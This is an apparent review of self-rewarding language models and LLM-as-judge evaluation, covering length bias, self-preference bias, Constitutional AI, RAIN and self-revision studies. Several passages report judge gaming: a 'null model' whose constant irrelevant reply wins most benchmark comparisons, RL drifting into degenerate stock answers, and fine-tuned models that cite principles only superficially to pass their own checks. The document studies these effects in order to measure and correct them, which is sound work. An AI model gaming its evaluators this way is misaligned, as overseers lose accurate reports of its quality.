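In mathematics, a single score for a long solution may give little information about which steps are sound. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions agreed with human evaluation only 32% of the time, while its comparisons of two possible next steps agreed 88%.

They built the training loop around such comparisons, using Qwen2.5-Math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. At each point in a solution, the model wrote six possible next steps and compared them in pairs. The best and worst steps became a DPO pair, and the model continued from the best one. If all six tied, it went back a step.

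The table shows the change in accuracy over three self-rewarded rounds, measured with answer keys. Two of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, contain only 30 and 40 problems, so the last column leaves them out:

| Model | What the model judges | Average gain, all six benchmarks | Average gain, four larger benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Whole solutions | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| 7B | Steps | +4.4 | +2.6 |
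| 72B | Whole solutions | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| 72B | Steps | +4.7 | +1.3 |

Judging steps worked better for both models, but most of the larger model's average gain came from eight additional correct answers on the two small benchmarks.

Here, too, the model's judging skill came from outside the self-rewarding loop. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on PRM800K, a public set of human labels for solution steps, and used it to identify good and bad steps. They then had OpenAI's o1 write judgments of those steps and kept the ones that agreed with the separate model. Training on these examples raised the 7B model's judging accuracy from 57.2% to 92.8%. The self-rewarded rounds then used the model's judgments to train its generation, and left its judging accuracy almost unchanged at 92.2%.

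The 72B model still benefited from judging candidates after self-rewarded training. Letting it choose among six candidates at each step raised its accuracy on the four larger benchmarks by an average of 0.9 points before the self-rewarded rounds and 0.8 points after them. Three rounds on a few thousand questions may have been too few to eliminate this gain.

A preference for length may also have reappeared, this time for longer individual steps. On MATH, the 72B model's steps became 58% longer over the three rounds, while the number of steps per solution fell from 8.4 to 5.5.

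### Gains by type of scorer

Where the training prompts were general instructions, the gains on AlpacaEval had no counterpart on GSM8K:

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate, scored by GPT-4 | GSM8K accuracy, scored by answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | 9.9% → 20.4% | 60.3% → 57.7% |
| Self-rewarding, Mistral-7B-Instruct (length-controlled) | 23.5% → 24.0% | 49.4% → 49.8% |
| Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, Mistral-7B-Instruct (length-controlled) | 22.1% → 35.0% | 49.2% → 48.9% |

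The replies may still have improved, since a model can learn to write clearer advice without getting better at arithmetic. The pattern also isn't universal. Wang and colleagues report that their method scored 54.4% on TruthfulQA, 2.7 points above the best result from ordinary self-rewarding. But answer keys can't confirm that open-ended replies improved, and there is little human evidence, mostly Yuan and colleagues' own ratings of replies to 50 prompts.

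All these experiments trained models released in 2023 or 2024. The 2026 results described earlier, such as Lee and Liang's training of Qwen3 models, come from mathematics, science and programming, so they don't show how much current models would gain on open-ended instructions. A stronger model may judge more accurately, but its best and worst replies may also differ less before training.

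## Language models as evaluators of self-selected outputs

When GPT-4 prefers a self-rewarded model's replies, the replies may be better, or GPT-4 may have the same preferences as the model that selected them. A win rate can't distinguish between these explanations. The evaluation is circular to the extent that GPT-4 makes the same errors as the model that selected the replies.

### Three degrees of circularity

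A judge's score for a reply depends on its quality, but also on tastes common to many language models, tastes particular to one model family, and errors particular to that judge. Selection favours replies that score well for any of these reasons. How much of the gain is spurious depends on what the evaluator has in common with the selector:

- The selecting model also evaluates. Every error that helped a reply win the selection can help it again in the evaluation.
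- A related model evaluates, such as a larger model from the same developer. It may avoid the selector's individual errors but share the family's tastes.
- An unrelated model evaluates, but it shares a general bias, such as a preference for long replies.

Suppose all of a model's replies are equally good and the selector's scores reflect only taste. The selector keeps the highest-scoring of four replies, and an evaluator compares it with a fifth, independent reply. If the evaluator gives the same scores as the selector, the selected reply wins 80% of the time, because the highest of five scores is equally likely to belong to any of the five replies. If the two sets of scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the selected reply wins about 65% of the time. Only an evaluator whose scores are unrelated to the selector's gives the correct figure of 50%.

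### A 56% win rate from length alone

An unrelated evaluator can produce a false gain even if it has only a mild bias. Suppose the selector keeps the longest of four equally good replies. It is longer than an independent fifth reply in 80% of cases. If the evaluator prefers the longer reply 60% of the time, the selected reply's win rate is:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

The false gain also grows with the number of samples. The longest of 16 replies is longer than an independent one in 94% of cases, which raises the win rate to 59%. A researcher who plotted these results could mistake the increase for a benefit of extra sampling.

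Studies conflict on whether current evaluators still favour longer replies. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. Even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation if longer replies tend to be better, so values this close to zero for every judge need confirmation. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports a bias towards verbose answers in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it covers.

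In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), several judges penalised obvious filler but rewarded statements lengthened with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no content. A judge can therefore pass a length-bias test that uses obvious filler and still favour replies that only look more substantial.

### Preference for one's own answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied self-preference in its own right. They used Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge pairs of unattributed summaries of news articles. Each pair contained the judge's own summary and one by another model or a person. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities.

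The evidence comes from having two models judge the same pairs of summaries. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% preference over GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5, applying the same standards, should give its own summaries 30%. In the experiment, the two figures added up to more than 100% for each pair of models. At least one model in each pair therefore favored its own summaries too much, but the sum doesn't show which.

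GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the versions that recognised their own work better also preferred it more strongly. When Panickssery and colleagues put false author labels on the summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured the one labelled as their own on one of the two news datasets, but there was no clear effect on the other. They suspect that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it.

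If a model overrates all its own outputs equally, its choice among them doesn't change, but its comparisons with other models' outputs can. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4's self-preference would favour GPT-4 Turbo and lower a trained model's win rate. This bias could still exaggerate the improvement between rounds if training made the model's replies more like GPT-4's.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

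A model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used answer keys to separate this justified preference from bias. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, a judge's preference for its own answer was justified if that answer was correct.

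On MATH-500, when the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly have good reason to favour their own answers, but are more biased than weak models on the questions they get wrong.

The first conclusion is weaker than it seems. Suppose a model has the correct answer in 90 of 100 such pairs and always votes for itself. Then 90% of its votes for itself are justified and its accuracy as a judge is 90%, even though it hasn't examined any answers. This may account for part of the correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 that Chen and colleagues found between models' accuracy at solving problems and at judging answers to them.

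The rate of undeserved votes has a different flaw. A judge that couldn't solve a question may be unable to judge anyone's answer to it, and a judge that flips a coin votes for its own wrong answer half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the preference for it fell. Only the difference can count as self-preference. These are their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

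| Judge | Preference for its own wrong answer | Excess over the control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |

Across nine datasets, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured preference. This percentage understates the remainder, because a judge choosing at random would score 50%, all of which the control removes. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B lost more than two thirds of its measured preference but still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points. The remainder also grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, although the largest model gave only 50 wrong answers to test. Roytburg and colleagues report similar results when the control answer was wrong in the same way, so a shared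 misconception probably doesn't explain the remainder.

On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect reversed. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to prefer an inferior summary if it had written the summary itself than if another model had. But GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this measurement also depends on a language model's judgment.

The studies also disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict helps the judge. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning substantially reduced undeserved votes, and that models trained to reason at length had the fewest. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with the control in place, and reasoning made some Qwen judges more biased.

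### Self-preference on open-ended replies

Without an answer key, researchers need another way to hold quality constant. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score replies to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a ten-point scale. They treated two replies as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then measured how often each of 20 other models chose its own reply in both presentation orders. They subtracted from this rate how often the model chose a designated reply when both replies came from other models.

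Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own replies 74.1% of the time and other models' replies 43.4% of the time, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own replies 19.3% of the time and other models' replies 42.2% of the time. Eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others. Llama-3.2-3B had almost no bias, but only because it hardly ever made the same choice when the order of the replies was switched.

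These figures depend on the two scorers, whose scores for the same reply differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two replies equal. If both scorers overrated Claude's style, Claude's accurate criticism of its own replies would look like a bias against itself. However, Yang and colleagues checked the labels against human judgments on deliberately difficult cases, and the labels matched the human judgments 79.8% of the time.

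Other studies subtract human ratings or the scores of unrelated judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) subtracts both and still finds that most judges favour their own model or family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also adjusts for human and outside ratings but finds no family effect larger than 0.035 standard deviations.

Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge to rank itself first. It gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 6.40, while its peers gave 8.15 and 8.29. After adjustment for Sol's strictness and its peers' ratings, its score for itself was 0.83 points higher than expected, about twice the difference between first and second place. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulates customer complaints, all four judges favoured models from their own families, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others.

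Models may also share a preference that doesn't depend on model family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that model judges prefer model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own outputs. Replacing a related evaluator with an unrelated one would not remove that bias.

### Correcting win rates for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the usual correction for length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a logistic regression predicts the evaluator's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two replies. The corrected win rate is the regression's average prediction with the length difference removed.

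In the example with four samples, the evaluator's log-odds of choosing the selected reply are +0.41 when it is longer and −0.41 when it is shorter. In the regression, length accounts for all of this and the model for none of it, so the corrected win rate is 50%. The correction raised the AlpacaEval leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' replies, from 0.93 to 0.98.

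The same arithmetic suggests how much length could have contributed to the original self-rewarding result, in which the win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4% while the replies more than doubled in length. If an evaluator prefers the longer of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, a reply's odds of winning are multiplied by 1.5 when it is longer and divided by 1.5 when it is shorter. If every reply had gone from shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's to longer, the odds would have risen by a factor of 2.25, raising the win rate from 9.9% to 19.8%. Real lengths overlap, so this preference would produce a smaller rise, but a stronger preference could make up the difference.

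Where researchers applied the correction, it removed nearly all of the gain from ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B-Instruct, but Meta-Rewarding still gained 13.9 points.

The length correction is imperfect. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. A corrected gain of a few points could therefore come from length, but a gain of 13.9 points is harder to explain that way. The correction can also remove real improvement if the replies are longer because they contain more useful information.

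### A constant answer with a high win rate

Length control also fails against deliberate manipulation. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Self-rewarding training isn't designed to search for such a response, but reinforcement learning can still produce degenerate answers, like the stock answer that appeared when researchers rewarded agreement. The risk is greatest when the evaluator also supplies the training reward.

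Judges have since improved in some respects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that position bias, a preference for a reply because it comes first or second, had almost disappeared from the 2026 judges. Norman and colleagues found more of it, with GPT-5.4 departing from an even split between the two positions by 8.3 points and the older Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Neither study tested the constant response, and a judge that scores ordinary replies fairly may still be vulnerable to a manipulated one.

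### What the other remedies leave standing

An answer key removes all three degrees of circularity, but only for tasks with definite answers. GSM8K's answer key showed no clear gain from self-rewarding on general instructions. Chen and colleagues note that many open-ended tasks contain checkable parts, such as the factual claims in an essay, so a key could partly test a reply's quality.

Blind human raters don't share a model family's preferences, but confirming a small gain takes many comparisons. The human comparison in the original self-rewarding paper supported its gains, but it used only 50 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. It takes about 280 independent comparisons to put a 56% win rate two standard errors above chance. Yang and colleagues estimate that three human ratings for each of 2,000 replies would cost $5,000 to $7,500, whereas their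 two model scorers cost $77.81.

A model's agreement with people doesn't make it a full substitute for them or for an answer key. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels are based on objective correctness.

A panel of judges from several model families reduces the influence of any one family. *AURA-Eval* (2026) replaced each judge that shared a developer with the model under test, which changed safety ratings by at most 2 points. In *CoEval* (2026), dropping these judges left every ranking unchanged. But *CompanionBench* (2026) points out that dropping different judges for different models makes the models' scores hard to compare, because some judges are stricter than others. It instead uses all the scores to estimate each judge's strictness and each model's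 quality together.

A panel of judges can't remove a bias that all its members share, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes of its own three judges. A majority vote can even amplify the bias. If three judges each prefer the longer reply 60% of the time, and their verdicts are otherwise independent, the majority prefers it 65% of the time. This raises the false win rate in the example with four samples from 56% to 59%. The self-rewarding win rates described earlier come from GPT-4 alone, so they don't show how much of the gain a mixed panel would confirm.

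Researchers can also use a held-out evaluator, one that took no part in selecting replies, training data or checkpoints. This prevents errors specific to the selector from affecting both the selection and the evaluation. Most of the reported self-rewarding gains would count under this rule, because Llama or Mistral models selected the replies and GPT-4 evaluated them. But GPT-4 could still share those models' preference for longer replies.

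Comparing replies from the same pool would remove more of the problem. For each prompt, the held-out evaluator would compare the selected reply with an unselected one from the same model and of nearly the same length. Neither length nor a preference for one model's work could then produce a win rate above 50%. Preferences for tone or formatting that the evaluator shares with the selecting model still could, so human raters would need to judge some of the comparisons.

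## Selection by a model's own verdicts on harm and instructions

A model that helps with a harmful request may still call its reply harmful when asked. If so, it could pick a harmless reply from its own samples more reliably than it writes one, and developers could use its verdicts to change its behaviour. Questions of harm rarely have an answer key, so the best evidence comes from human ratings. A program can check whether a reply follows certain instructions, however, and on those the judge had a clear advantage in one model but not in another in the FLORA experiments.

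### Choosing between two summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) made an early measurement with human labels in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models on human examples to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques of it. Each model learned all three tasks together, so the judge had no training that the generator lacked.

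The researchers then had each model write two summaries and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. In another version, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how serious each flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious one.

Human labellers found that both kinds of selection improved the summaries, except in models that couldn't do the task at all. Selection by the model's own score worked better than selection by its critiques, and this difference didn't shrink in more capable models. Saunders and colleagues infer that models may detect flaws that they don't put into words. Alternatively, they suggest, the judge may recognise the writing style of particular labellers and predict which of them tend to write flawed summaries.

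The human labels were imperfect too. When people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, other labellers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% with the model's critiques. Unassisted human evaluators can therefore miss flaws that the model detects.

### Constitutional AI and AI feedback

Anthropic applied model verdicts to harm in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with an assistant that human feedback had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and the training had two stages:

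1. The assistant critiqued and rewrote each of its replies four times, each time following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote two new replies to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices trained a reward model, which then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Human labels still supplied the preferences about helpfulness.

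Crowdworkers judged the constitutional models less harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the constitutional models, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer replies that explained their objections over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had rewarded evasion.

This is only loosely self-selection, because the judge in the second stage was usually a pretrained model, while the generator had already been trained on the rewritten replies. The first stage is closer, since one model wrote, critiqued and revised the replies. But when the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a less harmful version, the largest models did almost as well. The instruction to remove harmful content may therefore have mattered more than the critique. Too much reinforcement learning also led the model to tell many users that they were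 "valid, valued, and cared for".

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) tested how large the judge has to be. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on preferences from a language model. In their best-known result on harm, people rated 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% after training on human preferences and 64% before either kind of training. The judge for that result was a much larger PaLM 2 model, so the gain may reflect knowledge that the small model didn't have.

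They also tried judges no larger than the model in training, though not on harm. For summaries, the small judge agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time, but people preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 68% of comparisons. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the checkpoint that training started from, and it rated each reply from 1 to 10. People preferred the trained model's replies 66% of the time. This is direct evidence from human raters that a model's own verdicts can improve its open-ended replies. However, they didn't train a copy on random rewards, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the verdicts.

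### Choosing among 500 replies from a frozen model

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses a model's verdicts without any training. The model writes a few tokens, judges whether the text so far is harmful, and goes back to try other continuations if it is. The search favours continuations with good verdicts. On the larger models, it takes about four times as long as ordinary generation. Ten human raters judged 96.6% of Llama 2 13B's replies harmless with RAIN and 89.5% without it.

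The same paper contains a plain best-of-n test, in which the model picked its favourite from 500 complete replies. GPT-4 rated the results:

| Model | One sample harmless | Self-selected from 500 | RAIN | Accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| Llama 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

The small models judged harm at close to chance and gained almost nothing from 500 samples. Llama 30B gained 5.9 points out of a possible 17.8 at most, which is at least about a third of the available improvement. This gain is better evidence that the model can judge harm than its 81% accuracy, which a judge that approved everything could match if 82% of the replies were harmless.

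RAIN improved the small models by about 5 points even though their verdicts were barely better than guesses. Averaging many verdicts on partial replies may have extracted a weak signal. The search also favours continuations to which the model assigns high probability, which could make replies safer regardless of the verdicts. Running the search with random verdicts would test this.

The models behind these results all date from 2023 or earlier, and most had little or no training to avoid harm, so they had more to gain than a current assistant would.

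### A norm that only the judge sees

A simpler explanation for many of these gains is that only the judge is told which standard applies. RAIN prompts the judge to decide whether a reply is harmful, while the generator sees only the conversation. Constitutional AI likewise shows its principles to the critic and the judge but not to the model writing the first reply. The same explanation applies to self-rewarding training when only the judge sees the scoring rubric.

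Suppose a shop wants its assistant never to mention competitors. The model follows this rule in 40% of its replies when the prompt omits it and in 75% when the prompt states it. When a judge that knows the rule selects among replies written without it, 70% of the selected replies comply. Selection raises compliance by 30 points, but stating the rule in the generator's prompt raises it by 35 with a single sample. A fair test of what the verdicts add would include the rule in both the generator's and the judge's prompts.

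Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, come close to such a test. They put a constitution of 10 or 12 principles in the prompt for the first reply. The model then scored its reply from 1 to 5 on each principle, and if any score fell below 3, it wrote a critique and a revised reply. The constitutions contained unusual demands, such as avoiding anthropocentrism or including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. GPT-4.1 judged how often the replies violated a principle:

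| Model | 12 principles, first reply | 12 principles, after revision | 10 principles, first reply | 10 principles, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Violations fell in every case, so the missing norm can't explain the whole gain, but it can explain most of it. GPT-4.1-Mini's replies averaged 1.68 out of 5 without the 12 principles in its prompt, 4.55 with them, and 4.65 after revision. Stating the principles therefore accounts for about 97% of the rise. That share is probably unusually high, because few models would offer a non-Western historical parallel without being asked.

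The design also tests revision, which involves more than a verdict because the model rereads the principles next to a draft and gets another attempt at the reply. The whole procedure used five times as many tokens as a single reply with the 12 principles. A better test of self-selection alone would sample several replies with the constitution in the prompt, let the model choose one, and compare its choice with a randomly chosen reply.

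GPT-4.1-Mini's developers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless, so it rarely violated a constitution that contained only those principles. The violation rate went from 0.27% before revision to 0.20% after, and violations were too rare to show whether the model's verdicts helped.

Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-Mini on its revised replies. It then scored 4.60 with no constitution in the prompt, so it had largely learned the behaviour. But the revision procedure could give worse results with the fine-tuned models than with an ordinary one. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned models learned to mention principles by name, so replies that complied only superficially passed their own checks.

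### Training on verdicts about unfamiliar principles

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, the same group (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then trained models to draft, critique and revise in a single response. They first fine-tuned each model on examples written mostly by GPT-4.1. Next, during reinforcement learning, a judge rewarded revisions that beat the model's own draft, and drafts that beat the untrained model's reply. The constitutions changed from prompt to prompt, and the tests used principles the models had not seen in training.

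In one version, the judge was the untrained copy of the model itself, Tulu-3-8B. The baseline was again that untrained copy, with the constitution in its system prompt, so both sides knew the norm:

| Training | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards from the model's own untrained copy | 89.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards from a stronger judge | 94.7% |

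Most of the advantage came from the examples, and so partly from GPT-4.1. The model's own verdicts account for at most the 11-point difference between the first two rows. Their contribution may be smaller, because the reward also covered format and length, and the experiment had no control with random verdicts.

Claude Opus 4.8 decided these comparisons, which reduces the circularity because it belongs to a different model family from both judges. Human raters checked only the version trained with the stronger judge. They preferred it to the untrained Tulu model in 94.5% of 82 comparisons, close to Claude's figure, but the trained version's replies were also longer. Across all five models in the study, final replies averaged 238 tokens before training and 568 after. Win rates against prompted self-revision held up when the researchers kept only pairs in which the trained model's reply was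 shorter, but that check doesn't cover the comparison with the untrained model.

### Inability and disposition

Pass@N can suggest why a model behaves badly by default. If good behaviour almost never appears among its samples, the model may be unable to produce it. If it appears often but isn't the default, the model has a disposition that selection or training can shift. This distinction is an inference from how selection works, and none of these studies establishes it.

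As with correctness, the rate of harmless responses has to be measured separately for each prompt. A model that is harmless 30% of the time overall may give some harmless responses to every prompt, in which case selection can help, or it may give only harmless responses to some prompts and none to the rest, in which case selection can't help.

Llama 30B's results suggest a disposition to reply harmlessly to some prompts. It selected a harmless reply for 88.1% of prompts, so at least that share of its pools must have contained one, whereas 82.2% of single samples were harmless. But a pool of 500 can make rare behaviour look readily available, because a reply with a probability of 0.5% appears in 92% of such pools and only 4% of pools of eight.

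A low pass@N is weak evidence that a model can't follow a norm unless the prompt states that norm. GPT-4.1-Mini rarely satisfied the 12 principles until the prompt stated them, and then it satisfied nearly all of them. A high pass@N can mislead because gibberish and blanket refusals pass as harmless, so the count should include only replies that are also useful.

More recent work finds models acting against their own stated judgment. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested whether open-weight models recognised a harm and whether they helped with it anyway. They did both in 79% of cases involving surveillance but only 4% of those involving trafficking. Since the models recognised the harm in those surveillance cases, their help looks more like a disposition to comply. But recognising that a question's topic is harmful doesn't show that a model could pick the least harmful of several replies.

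*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) makes the comparison tighter by using the same scenario twice. A model first judges, as an observer, what would be right, then acts in the scenario as an agent, and its action is logged. The paper calls the difference a judgment–action gap. Selection could narrow such a gap only if the model sometimes takes the action it endorses and still endorses that action when judging its own behaviour.

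### Why neither case shows what a model cares about

A model's verdict on a reply is another output, written in response to another prompt. The model can learn from human text which replies people call harmful, and apply that knowledge when asked, without it influencing what the model does otherwise. So the fact that selection can correct a disposition does not show that the model "really" wants to behave well.

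The goal also depends on the judging prompt. When Li and colleagues used RAIN to make models write positive film reviews, the share of positive reviews from Llama 7B rose from 62.1% to 82.1%. This doesn't show that Llama cares about praising films. The harmlessness experiments use the same procedure with a different question, so their success doesn't show a deeper preference for harmlessness either.

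A model's inability to produce a certain kind of reply is no better evidence of its motives. A model that never gives a harmless reply to some prompt may lack the skill to write one, just as a model that never gives a harmful reply may not know how to do harm.

When Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a constitution, the model's replies became more combative, but it still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. This shows that its training holds up against that particular instruction, but not why. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) points out that a model can produce safe replies without ethical reasoning, by suppressing keywords or repeating memorised refusals.
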